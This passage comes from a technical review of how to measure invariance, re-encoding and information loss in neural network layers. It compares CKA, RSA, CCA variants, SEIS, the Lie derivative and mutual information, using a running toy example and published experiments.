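The singular values of W measure how much it stretches each direction. For an orthogonal map they are all 1, but in the fitted maps they were far from 1 and very unequal. Krey and colleagues summarise the spread with an entropy, which would be ln 1,024 ≈ 6.93 if all 1,024 values were equal. At ConvNeXt's deepest stage the entropy was between 5.4 and 6.5, equivalent to about 220 to 670 equal values.

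They conclude that the edits scale and mix features instead of just rotating them. Singular values alone can't prove this, because fitting can also shrink directions unevenly, as ridge regression did in the running example, where the true map was an exact rotation. But the singular values and the orthogonal map's failures together make the conclusion reasonable.

Next, they set all but the largest singular values of W to zero. At the deepest ConvNeXt stage, the edit was visible even at the lowest rank they tried, and raising the rank mostly restored details of the car and background. Some edits weakened as the rank increased. However, W has to reproduce the unchanged parts of the image as well as the edit. The singular values of W − I, which represents only the change, would more directly measure how many directions the edit needs.

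### Prediction and the image reconstructor

According to Krey and colleagues, a shared linear map is often enough to predict the activations of edited images, but this doesn't establish that the representation itself is linear. A curved set of activations can look nearly flat over the range that the training images cover.

One of their own experiments supports this caution. They fitted a linear map to a 10° hue change and applied it 36 times, which should have returned every colour to its original hue. Every image eventually broke down, some after more steps than others. The training images did not cover all hues, and errors accumulated. Short sequences of different edits worked better. For example, a map could make bedding blue after a 90° rotation even though its training images were all upright.

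Even the claim about prediction depends on the method used to turn activations into images. That method was *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025), which trains a diffusion model to generate images that match a given grid of activations. A diffusion model has learned what realistic images look like, so it may turn an inaccurate prediction into a convincing image.

As a check, Krey and colleagues changed activations in random directions by as much as the fitted map had changed them. For ConvNeXt, the map's predictions gave better images than random changes of the same size or half that size. For SwinV2 and DINOv3, the half-size random changes did about as well as the map or slightly better. This shows that the map's direction matters, but a map can beat random noise and still make errors that the reconstructor hides. Krey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the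 map's contribution from the reconstructor's.

They also argue that comparing linear with nonlinear maps is safer, because both use the same reconstructor at each stage and its limitations largely cancel out. That holds only if the reconstructor responds to both maps' errors in the same way, and there are signs that it doesn't at ConvNeXt's deepest stage. When errors were measured directly on activations, the transformer predicted the size of the changes more accurately than the linear map (root-mean-square error of 4.42 against 5.99), and the directions were similar. Yet the linear map usually gave the lower pixel error.

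In the same measurements, before any reconstruction, the predicted change had an average cosine of about 0.82 to 0.87 with the true change for rotations and conversion to greyscale. The cosine was much lower for coloured rectangles and removed objects, and close to zero for horizontal mirroring, probably because little systematic change remained to be predicted. Both maps also underestimated large changes, as regression usually does when it can't predict the outcome exactly. Reporting R² against the unchanged activations for every map and stage would test the claim about prediction without the reconstructor.

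## Similarity scores that need no fitted map

Researchers often want one number per layer, without having to choose a class of maps or set a penalty. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most similarity measures into two families. Regression, Procrustes alignment and CCA match directions in X with directions in Y. CKA and RSA instead compare how the inputs relate to each other within X and within Y. (CCA appears in this section because people usually report only its correlations and ignore the directions it finds.)

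Comparing relations between inputs became popular in neuroscience, where nobody knows which neuron in one brain corresponds to which in another. *Representational geometry*, a review of the approach, explains that the comparison doesn't require this correspondence. When one network receives original and transformed inputs, researchers can use the same approach to avoid estimating how the transformation has recombined the neurons' activations.

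### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment as a way to compare neural networks. The linear version takes four steps.

1. Subtract each column's mean from X and from Y.
2. Compute XXᵀ and YYᵀ, two N × N tables that contain the dot product of every pair of inputs.
3. Multiply the tables entry by entry and add up the results.
4. Divide by the size of each table, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

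The result is the cosine between the two tables, or as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it, a measure of the angle between them. The same number comes from

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

which needs only D × D matrices and is cheaper when there are more inputs than neurons.

Rotating X leaves its table unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Uniform rescaling cancels in the last step. Conversely, linear CKA is 1 only if the tables are proportional, so Y must be a rotated or reflected copy of X, possibly rescaled. A score of 1 is therefore evidence only of this restricted kind of equivariance.

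The three versions of the running example give:

- Rotated: 68 / (√68 × √68) = 1.
- Stretched: 128 / (√68 × √1088) = 8/17, or about 0.47.
- Flattened: 64 / (√68 × 8), or about 0.97.

As with Procrustes alignment, the stretched version scores lower than the flattened one, but the gap is much wider. A formula from Kornblith and colleagues explains why:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

Here λᵢ is the sum of squared activations along X's ith principal direction, and uᵢ is a unit vector that records where each input lies along it. μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for Y. Each match between a direction in X and one in Y is weighted by the product of their variances.

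In the running example, the directions that still have variance after each transformation match the original directions exactly, so CKA reduces to the cosine between two lists of variances. These variances are (8, 2) for X, (8, 32) for the stretched version and (8, 0) for the flattened one. As vectors, (8, 2) and (8, 0) point in nearly the same direction, while (8, 32) points in a quite different one.

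As the stretch becomes stronger, CKA falls towards 0.24, which is also the score of a version that keeps the second neuron and sets the first to zero. A low score can therefore occur when a layer strongly amplifies one feature or when it deletes another.

### Kernel CKA

Kernel CKA replaces the dot products with another measure of similarity between inputs. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

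Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. Subtracting column means from X has no effect on these values, so the researcher centres the table itself by computing HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/N and 1 is a column of ones. If L is the corresponding table for Y, then

CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) tr(LHLH)).

Up to a constant factor, the numerator is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which statisticians developed to test whether two variables are independent.

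The width σ determines how much small distances matter relative to large ones. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, separately for each set of activations. Uniform rescaling therefore doesn't change the score, though it would with a fixed σ. Rotations don't change the score either, because they leave all distances the same.

With σ equal to the median distance, the stretched version of the running example scores 0.72 and the flattened one 0.92. Linear CKA also scores the flattened version higher, but with a larger gap.

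### RSA

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis to neuroscience in 2008. In the version used here, the researcher computes the Euclidean distance between every pair of inputs, once in X and once in Y, and correlates the two lists of N(N − 1)/2 distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that the distances show which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises.

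| Pair of inputs | Original | Stretched | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 2.24 | 4.47 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is −1 for the stretched version. Inputs 1 and 2 have gone from furthest apart to closest together, and inputs 3 and 4 from closest together to furthest apart. For the flattened version the correlation is 1 because the order is unchanged, even though inputs 3 and 4 are now identical. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is −0.44 for the stretched version and 0.85 for the flattened one. Using only four inputs exaggerates the effect, but a rank correlation can also miss merged inputs in larger datasets if they were already each other's closest neighbours.

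RSA is a family of scores. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes each score as a choice of two functions, one that compares inputs to produce a table and one that compares the tables. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a change that leaves the table the same can't affect the final score, so the function that compares inputs largely determines the score's invariances.

RSA is invariant to orthogonal transformations when it uses Euclidean or cosine distance, but not when it uses correlation distance, a common choice defined as 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activations across neurons. Correlation distance first subtracts each activation's average over its neurons, and a rotation can change that average. In the running example, inputs 1 and 3 have a correlation of −1 in X and +1 in the rotated version, so their distance falls from 2 to 0. The effect is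 small in a layer where these averages are close to zero relative to the size of the activations. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes RSA as invariant to orthogonal transformations, but this does not hold for the correlation distance it uses.

### When RSA and CKA are the same

Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA and CKA become largely equivalent after one extra centring step in RSA. The linear case follows from the formula for a squared distance. Writing K for XXᵀ,

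‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

In the table of squared distances, Kᵢᵢ is constant along row i and Kⱼⱼ is constant down column j. Subtracting the row and column means and adding back the overall mean therefore removes both terms, leaving −2K if X is centred. The cosine between two tables treated this way equals linear CKA. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, also states the result for nonlinear variants.

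Centring the activations cannot replace this step, because it leaves all distances unchanged. Standard RSA subtracts only one overall mean, as part of the Pearson correlation, and leaves out the diagonal of the table. For the stretched version, the Pearson correlation between squared distances is −0.37, while the same distances give 0.47 after row and column centring. Papers that report RSA should therefore state which distance, correlation and centring they used.

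The two scores still often lead to similar conclusions. Wu and colleagues compared 35 image networks and measured how well each score separated networks of different families. Their measure was the gap between within-family and between-family similarity, relative to the spread of those similarities. RSA reached 3.95 and linear CKA 3.91. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a reason to expect such agreement in *Contravariance Theory*. Amplifying or duplicating a feature increases its weight by the same amount in both scores' tables of pairwise similarities, and the scores differ only in how they process the tables afterwards.

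### CCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction w in X and a direction v in Y that maximize the correlation between the inputs' positions along them, Xw and Yv. This maximum is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then repeats the search, requiring the positions along each new pair of directions to be uncorrelated with those along the earlier pairs.

In practice, software finds all pairs at once. It first whitens each set of activations fully, so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance:

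Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Q_Y = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2).

The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. Papers usually report their mean or the mean of their squares.

Whitening removes differences in scale between directions, so CCA ignores every invertible linear change. The rotated and stretched versions both score 1. In the flattened version, the first correlation is 1 and the second is undefined, because one neuron of Y no longer varies. Counting the undefined correlation as zero gives a mean of 0.5, but averaging only over directions that still vary gives 1, so a paper should specify which it does.

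CCA detects the lost neuron if the mean includes the zero correlation, but only because the neuron is lost completely. If the transformation multiplied the second neuron by 0.001 instead of 0, both canonical correlations would be 1, while linear CKA would stay at 0.97. This sensitivity to tiny amounts of variance makes CCA unreliable when some directions contain little more than noise.

CCA's invariance causes a second problem. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score that ignores all invertible linear changes can't distinguish between sets of activations when there are at least as many neurons as inputs and the activations are linearly independent. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 neurons, all canonical correlations would normally be 1 whatever the transformation did. CKA and RSA don't have this limitation, though small samples can also bias them. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment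 from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that recording only some of the neurons biases CKA too. Using the whole layer, when it is available, avoids this bias.

### SVCCA and PWCCA

Two variants try to stop low-variance directions from having so much influence.

SVCCA (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first reduces X and Y to their main principal components, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. Raghu and colleagues present it as invariant to affine transformations, but Kornblith and colleagues add that this holds only if the transformation doesn't change which components are kept.

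In the stretched version, the SVCCA score depends on the threshold. A 99% threshold keeps both directions in X and in Y, and the score is 1. A 75% threshold would keep only the first neuron of X and only the second neuron of Y, because each has 80% of the total variance in its own set. These two neurons are uncorrelated, so the score would be 0. Real thresholds are higher, but real layers also have more directions near the cut-off, so SVCCA can still keep different directions in X and Y.

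Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, comes from Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. It keeps every direction but takes a weighted mean of the correlations:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|.

Here hᵢ is the vector of the inputs' positions along the ith canonical direction of X, scaled to unit length, and xⱼ is the column of X for neuron j. Directions that account for more of X's activity get more weight. In the flattened version, the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, so PWCCA is 0.67 if the missing correlation counts as zero.

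The weights come from X alone, so exchanging X and Y can change the score. The weights also sum absolute values over neurons, so rotating X changes them. If Y is an invertible linear function of X, every correlation is 1, so the score is 1 whatever the weights are.

PWCCA is close to a regression score. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the correlations, and also the dot products in the weights, gives exactly the R² for predicting X from Y. For the flattened version, the weights become 8 and 2 and the result is 0.8, the same as the reverse R² found earlier by fitting a map.

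### How the scores relate

Procrustes alignment, CKA and CCA all use singular values. They differ in whether they whiten the activations first and whether they add the singular values or their squares.

| | Sum of singular values | Sum of squared singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations (XᵀY) | Procrustes similarity r | Linear CKA |
| Whitened activations (Q_XᵀQ_Y) | Mean canonical correlation | Mean squared canonical correlation |

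Squaring gives the largest singular values more influence, so linear CKA depends even more than Procrustes alignment on the directions with the most variance. It penalises the stretched version more than Procrustes alignment does, and the flattened version less.

| Score | Rotated | Stretched | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Kernel CKA, σ = median distance | 1 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
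| RSA, Spearman, Euclidean distance | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity r | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Mean canonical correlation, missing one counted as 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| PWCCA with weights from X, missing one counted as 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Kornblith and colleagues also consider scores between these extremes, using CCA with a ridge penalty on both sets of activations. With no penalty, this is ordinary CCA. As both penalties grow, the score approaches linear CKA when suitably normalised. If only X is penalised, the score approaches the R² for predicting X from Y as the penalty grows, with a different normalisation.

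### What high and low CKA imply about fitted maps

If linear CKA is close enough to 1, a good Procrustes fit must exist. Yamins and Nayebi proved a bound on its error. Let c be the CKA score. After rescaling XXᵀ to the same size as YYᵀ, let k be the rank of the difference between the two tables, which is at most 2D. Some rotation or reflection of X, with one scale factor, then leaves at most this share of Y's variance unexplained:

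√(2k(1 − c)) × ‖YYᵀ‖ / ‖Y‖².

For the flattened version, c is 0.970 and k is 2, so the bound is 0.35. The best such map leaves 0.20 unexplained. An unrestricted linear map fits the same inputs at least as well.

In a real layer, k may be in the thousands, so "close enough" can mean extremely close. Suppose one direction holds half the variance in both X and Y and matches perfectly, and the other half is spread equally over 1,000 directions that are unrelated between X and Y. Linear CKA is then 0.999, yet no linear map from X to Y can explain more than half the variance. This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound is about 1 in this case.

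The implication doesn't hold in the other direction. Yamins and Nayebi construct pairs of activations that an exact, invertible linear map connects, but whose CKA is

2M / (M² + 1),

which approaches zero as M grows. One set has M identical copies of one feature and a single copy of another, and the second set has the reverse. The stretched version is equivalent to the case M = 4, since the ratio of variances changes from 4:1 to 1:4, and the formula gives 8/17 again. With M = 100, CKA is 0.02 and the Procrustes similarity is 0.20, while CCA and the R² of a linear map are both 1.

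Two recordings from the same network have the same number of neurons, but a transformation that amplifies one feature and weakens another affects the scores in the same way as copying neurons. The next step after a low CKA score or a poor Procrustes fit is therefore to fit a linear map.

Even a linear map can miss a regular change if the change is curved. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, give the example of a flat sheet of activations and the same sheet rolled up. Distances along the sheet are identical, but the two are very different under CKA and Procrustes alignment, which measure straight through the surrounding space. Their alternative uses each network's derivatives to compare how strongly the networks stretch small changes to their inputs. To compare original and transformed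 inputs, the two networks could be φ and φ ∘ g.

### Tests of the scores on pairs of networks

Much of CKA's popularity comes from a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten networks with the same architecture from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for small convolutional networks and for transformers trained to translate, with the transformer activations recorded after each residual connection.

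| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| Kernel CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 98.1 |

CKA did far better than the other scores on convolutional networks, but ordinary CCA beat linear CKA on transformers. The best score evidently depends on the architecture and, for transformers, on where in the layer the activations are recorded. The test checks whether a score can recognise the same layer in another network, which requires ignoring differences that arise by chance in training. To study a transformation, a score must instead distinguish a change in how information is encoded from a loss of information.

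### When the measure decides the trend

Researchers often plot these similarity scores against depth, and the choice of measure can determine whether the curve rises or falls. If a transformation affected an early layer like the stretched version and a later layer like the flattened one, linear CKA would rise from 0.47 to 0.97 with depth, while the mean canonical correlation would fall from 1 to 0.5.

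A real disagreement of this kind appears in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026), which compared 16 language models, from BERT to Llama and Mistral, on the same sentences. Some sets of sentences were diverse, and in others the sentences shared one property, such as meaning or syntactic form. Wu and Khosla used RSA with correlation distance and Spearman correlation. They also fitted Procrustes and unrestricted linear maps from one model to another, and scored these by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

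Measured by RSA, the models became less alike from the early layers onwards for every set of sentences. Procrustes alignment and linear maps gave the same result for sentences with the same meaning, the same task or the same relations between different entities. But both showed similarity rising through the middle layers for sentences with the same syntactic form, and rising less for sentences from the same context and for the diverse sample. So for some kinds of sentences, whether the models appear to converge before drifting apart depends on the measure.

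RSA's use of ranks may explain part of the difference. If many sentences are almost equally far apart, small movements can reorder their distances and lower RSA while hardly affecting a fitted map. Wu and Khosla also found that the models agreed on the broad arrangement of the sentences but much less on which of the nearby ones were closest. On ordinary web text, RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 over only the pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 0.5% in either model.

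Some of their findings held for all three measures. At every depth, similarity was lowest for sentences with the same syntactic form. Changing the negation in one model's input sentence also lowered similarity more than changing its syntax, who did what to whom, or the order of events.

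## Separating invariance, re-encoding and lost information

Describing how an input transformation affects a layer requires at least two numbers. One measures how much the activations change, and the other measures how well one can recover the original activations from the new ones. The running example shows why one number isn't enough.

| Score | Unchanged | Rotated | Stretched | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
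| Sum of squared distances | 0 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Mean canonical correlation, missing one counted as 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The flattened version looks almost unchanged when measured by distance. The mean canonical correlation is the same for the other three versions, and CKA gives a rotation the same score as no change.

A real layer can also combine invariance, re-encoding and information loss. If some neurons keep the same activations when the input is rotated, others swap theirs and the rest stop responding, an average over the layer could take almost any value. Several research groups have therefore built measures for this problem. The earlier ones require the researcher to specify how the activations should change.

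### Matching channels one by one

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, compare individual channels of image networks. Their method rotates or shifts the original image's grid of activations so that its positions match those of the transformed image. It then computes two scores for each channel c:

- invariance = S(φ(g(x))_c, gφ(x)_c)
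- equivariance = the largest value of S(φ(g(x))_c, gφ(x)_c′) over all channels c′

Here S is the Pearson correlation across grid positions, and gφ(x) is the original activation with its grid transformed. A layer's score is the average over its channels. The curve detectors described earlier, which exchange roles when the image rotates, would have high equivariance and low invariance.

The paper's formula for invariance omits the grid transformation, probably by mistake. Bruintjes and colleagues tested the measure on a small network whose filters are unchanged by rotation, and the network scored perfect invariance. Such filters produce feature maps that rotate with the image, so the network can score perfectly only if the measure also rotates the original feature map. "Invariance" here therefore means same-equivariance, as it did for Lenc and Vedaldi's invariant channels, but this method needs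 no fitted map.

The similarity scores use Pearson correlation instead of cosine because cosine depends on the average activation, which varies from layer to layer. In a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, cosine scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for scores based on Pearson correlation.

For rotations, early and middle layers had much more equivariance than invariance, so different channels detected rotated versions of the same feature. Training on rotated digits made a clear difference only in the late layers. For shifts, the equivariance and invariance scores were the same, so the networks did not use different channels for different positions. Training on randomly cropped images raised both scores from the middle layers onwards.

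The equivariance score matches each channel to only one other channel, so it misses mixtures. It also misses changes of sign. In the rotated version of the running example, correlating neurons across the four inputs gives a score of 0.5, although the change is a perfect rotation. Two channels can also match the same original. If both neurons of Y were copies of X's first neuron, the score would be 1 even though the second neuron's information had been lost.

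A layer with more channels is also more likely to show a high correlation by chance, which makes comparisons between layers of different widths less reliable. This bias would make wider networks look more equivariant, so it can't explain why Bruintjes and colleagues found less translation equivariance in them.

The method works only for rotations by multiples of 90° and shifts by whole pixels, because the transformed grid has to line up with the original one.

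### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the response to very small transformations instead. Let g_t be a rotation by a small angle t. The method rotates the input by t, runs the network, applies the opposite rotation to the output, and measures how fast the result changes as t moves away from 0:

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

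Here f is the network, or part of it, and ρ(g_t) is how its output should change when the input rotates. If the output changes this way, the two rotations cancel and the derivative is zero. The local equivariance error (LEE) is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over inputs, divided by the number of outputs.

The researcher has to supply ρ. The example code rotates grid-shaped outputs back and leaves all other outputs unchanged. For a plain vector of activations, LEE therefore measures invariance, so even a perfectly regular change counts as an error.

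Its main advantage is that it can trace the error to individual layers. For a layer f that follows a layer h, the chain rule gives

L(f ∘ h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J (Lh)(x),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). The first term is the error that f introduces, and the second is the earlier error after f has amplified or reduced it.

Gruver and colleagues used this to trace much of the error in image networks to aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse for the detail in a pattern. At eight equally spaced points, a wave with five cycles has the same values as one with three cycles running in the opposite direction. Shifting the sampled image then moves the five-cycle wave 3/5 of the intended distance in the wrong direction. Downsampling causes aliasing by making the grid coarser, and nonlinear functions such as ReLU cause it by adding finer detail than the grid can represent.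 Testing only whole-pixel shifts misses these errors.

Gruver and colleagues found that, across 410 image classifiers, more accurate networks tended to have lower translation error. At the same accuracy, they found no significant difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Bruintjes and colleagues found more translation equivariance in convolutional networks. The two results are compatible because Gruver and colleagues measured how a network's output responds to tiny shifts, while Bruintjes and colleagues measured early and middle layers under shifts of 1 to 32 whole pixels.

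In *What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues use a similar comparison for larger transformations, such as 45° rotations. They rotate each channel of the original activation and compute its cosine with the same channel for the rotated image. They point out that this comparison does not account for transformations that permute or mix channels. For networks designed to permute channels in a known way, they match the channels according to the design.

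### SEIS

SEIS (Lin, Farrahi and Cai) does not require the researcher to know how the grid positions move. It uses CCA but, unlike the comparisons in the previous section, treats each grid position as a column and each image-channel pair as a row. With 100 images, 64 channels and an 8 × 8 grid, X and Y each have 6,400 rows and 64 columns.

As in SVCCA, a singular value decomposition first reduces X and Y to the directions that explain 99% of the variance, and CCA then compares the two sets of directions. The equivariance score is high when some linear recombination of grid positions brings X and Y into agreement. The invariance score is high only when they agree without one. This gives three possible readings:

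| Equivariance score | Invariance score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Invariance |
| High | Low | Re-encoding |
| Low | Low | Lost information |

Rotating a grid by 90° reorders the columns, which CCA ignores, so the equivariance score stays high while the invariance score falls.

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) reports an independent check of SEIS. Identical activations scored 1 for both equivariance and invariance, and SEIS correctly classified a rotated grid as re-encoded. Activations for unrelated images scored 0.136 for equivariance and 0.077 for invariance, so a low score may be no better than chance.

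They then changed the channels as well, using a steerable network, which is built so that rotating the image transforms the activations by a known rule. Part of this rule recombines the channels. This loses no information, but SEIS classified the information as destroyed because row i of X and row i of Y must come from the same channel, and CCA can recombine columns but not rows. A low equivariance score can therefore mean that channels have exchanged roles, which is what Bruintjes and colleagues found in early layers under rotation.

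In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Lin and colleagues found that equivariance was about 0.95 in early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Training on transformed images raised invariance throughout the network and kept equivariance higher in deeper layers. The rise in invariance with depth is good evidence that later layers respond less to the transformation. The fall in equivariance could come from lost information, increasing recombination of channels, or both.

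Equivariance fell similarly in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101, from 0.94 to 0.51. In a vision transformer, it started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 in the middle layers and ended at 0.47. Removing the transformer's positional encoding, which tells the network where each patch of the image lies, lowered its average equivariance from 0.56 to 0.47. The transformer's invariance was mostly between 0.03 and 0.06, no higher than the 0.077 for unrelated images in the other study. That baseline may differ between networks, so it would have to be measured on the transformer before these values could be taken as evidence of even weak invariance.

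The trends for ResNet-101 hardly changed when Lin and colleagues varied the variance threshold between 95% and 99.5%. But SEIS needs activations on a grid, so it can't analyse pooled activations or the final-token activations used in many language-model studies.

### Mutual information

Schlesinger and colleagues also propose a test that makes no assumption about how the activations change. It asks whether the original activation determines the transformed one, and the reverse. For a finite set of possible activations, the score is the normalised mutual information

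NMI = 2I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y)).

The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to identify an original activation, and H(Y) is the same for the transformed one. The mutual information I(X; Y) is how many fewer bits are needed, on average, to identify one activation when the other is known. Normalized mutual information (NMI) is 1 exactly when each activation in a pair determines the other.

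In the running example, the four inputs have four different activations in X, so H(X) is 2 bits. The rotated and stretched versions also have four different activations, so NMI is 1 for both. In the flattened version, inputs 3 and 4 share an activation, so H(Y) and I(X; Y) are both 1.5 bits and NMI is 3/3.5, or 0.86.

A value below 1 rules out equivariance in the mathematicians' sense, where an invertible rule connects the two activations. If such a rule existed, linear or not, it would let one compute each activation from the other. (Under the looser definition given earlier, the flattened version still counts as equivariant.)

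An NMI of 1 does not prove equivariance in any useful sense, because the rule may be only a lookup table. If the transformed activations for inputs 1 to 4 were (0, 1), (2, 0), (0, −1) and (−2, 0), NMI would be 1, but no linear map could produce them. The original activations for inputs 1 and 2 were opposites, and a linear map would have kept them opposite. The function φ ∘ g ∘ φ⁻¹ discussed earlier has the same problem.

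Schlesinger and colleagues demonstrate this on all 65,536 possible 16-bit images, using quarter turns. The Laplacian filter is exactly equivariant because it treats all four directions alike, whereas the Sobel filter is not because it responds to brightness changes in only one direction. As a control, they also measured the mutual information after shuffling the pairs.

| Filter and description of the output | Mutual information as share of entropy | Bits with shuffled pairs | Bits above shuffled pairs |
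|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, full output | 1.000 | 16.00 | 0 |
| Laplacian, by quadrant | 1.000 | 0.82 | 6.50 |
| Sobel, full output | 0.510 | 2.61 | 2.00 |
| Sobel, by quadrant | 0.195 | 0.20 | 1.06 |

Without a filter, every image has its own output, so even a random pairing is one-to-one and gets a perfect score. The full Laplacian output has almost the same problem, because it takes 45,707 different values, with fewer than two images per value on average. Shuffled pairs therefore share 14.37 bits. Grouping the output by quadrant reduces it to 486 values and makes the difference between true and shuffled pairs clear.

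In these comparisons, "lost information" means only what the transformation removed from the activations. The Laplacian filter maps 65,536 images to 45,707 outputs, so it discards some information about the image, but it discards the same distinctions before and after a rotation. NMI and the other measures here therefore don't detect that loss.

Real activations are continuous, so two are almost never identical. Each recorded activation therefore gets its own symbol, as in the first row of the table, and the score is 1 for any pairing.

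### CKA as a practical substitute

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use 1 − CKA as the error. CKA is low for many scrambles that mutual information doesn't detect, and the rearranged activations in the last example score 0.37. But CKA can also fall when a lossless change, such as giving every output a new label, alters the relative distances between inputs. Mutual information stays the same under such a change.

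This is less of a problem for steerable networks, which are usually designed so that their features transform orthogonally, but ordinary trained networks have no such guarantee. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property of dot products to explain how a transformer can ignore rotations of a point cloud, a set of points in space. Rotating the cloud leaves all dot products between points the same, so attention scores based on them need not change. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, attention patterns stayed nearly constant under rotation.

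Point clouds also provide the clearest comparison with the Lie derivative. Schlesinger and colleagues compared a network that is exactly equivariant to rotations in a plane with three ordinary fully connected networks. Lower values of the Lie derivative should mean greater equivariance.

| Network | Lie-derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 0.9999 | 0.000000 |
| Fully connected, trained with rotations | 0.3702 | 0.008651 |
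| Fully connected, trained without rotations | 0.6413 | 0.042468 |
| Fully connected, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.460116 |

The Lie-derivative measure ranks the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. There are two separate reasons for this.

The measure is based on the assumption that features should stay the same, but the equivariant network's features rotate. A point moving around a circle covers one radius per radian, so if each pair of neurons rotates with the input, the derivative is as long as the activation. Schlesinger and colleagues divide the length of the derivative by the length of the activation, which gives 1, almost exactly the value in the table. The value of 1 correctly shows that these features are not invariant, but it would be a mistake to call it an equivariance error.

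The untrained network scores well because its output hardly depends on its input. Its gradient was over 700 times smaller than those of the other networks, so rotating the input barely changed its activations. The activations were still far from zero, so dividing the change by their length gives a small error. Kvinge and colleagues avoid this in a related measure of invariance by dividing by the average distance between the activations of different images. They also found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than trained ones, so low sensitivity is not evidence of a learned symmetry.

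The two columns together distinguish re-encoding from invariance, which CKA alone can't do. For the exactly equivariant network, the Lie derivative shows that the activations change and CKA shows that the relations between inputs don't, so the change is a re-encoding. If the network were invariant, both errors would be zero.

Schlesinger and colleagues also tested LieGG, a method for finding transformations that leave a network's output unchanged. It ranked the four networks correctly, but failed on a network they built whose output rotates with its input. LieGG's error was 0.437 for this output and 0.00003 for an invariant one, while 1 − CKA was zero for both.

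In a larger experiment on six kinds of task, including image recognition, fluid flow and stress prediction, training on rotated data usually raised CKA in the last layer. The exception was colouring greyscale images, perhaps because that task relies more on texture than on position. A higher CKA could mean that the last layer had become more invariant to rotation, or that it changed more regularly with rotation. Invariance is a likely explanation for image recognition, because rotating an image doesn't change its label.

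### Damage from rotating pixels

Rotating a digital image by an angle other than a multiple of 90° blurs fine detail, because the new pixels fall between the old ones and software has to interpolate. The corners can also move out of the frame. A layer could respond to rotation in a perfectly regular way and still appear irregular because of this slight damage. Kvinge and colleagues suspected such damage when they found that equivariance declined with depth even in networks designed to preserve it.

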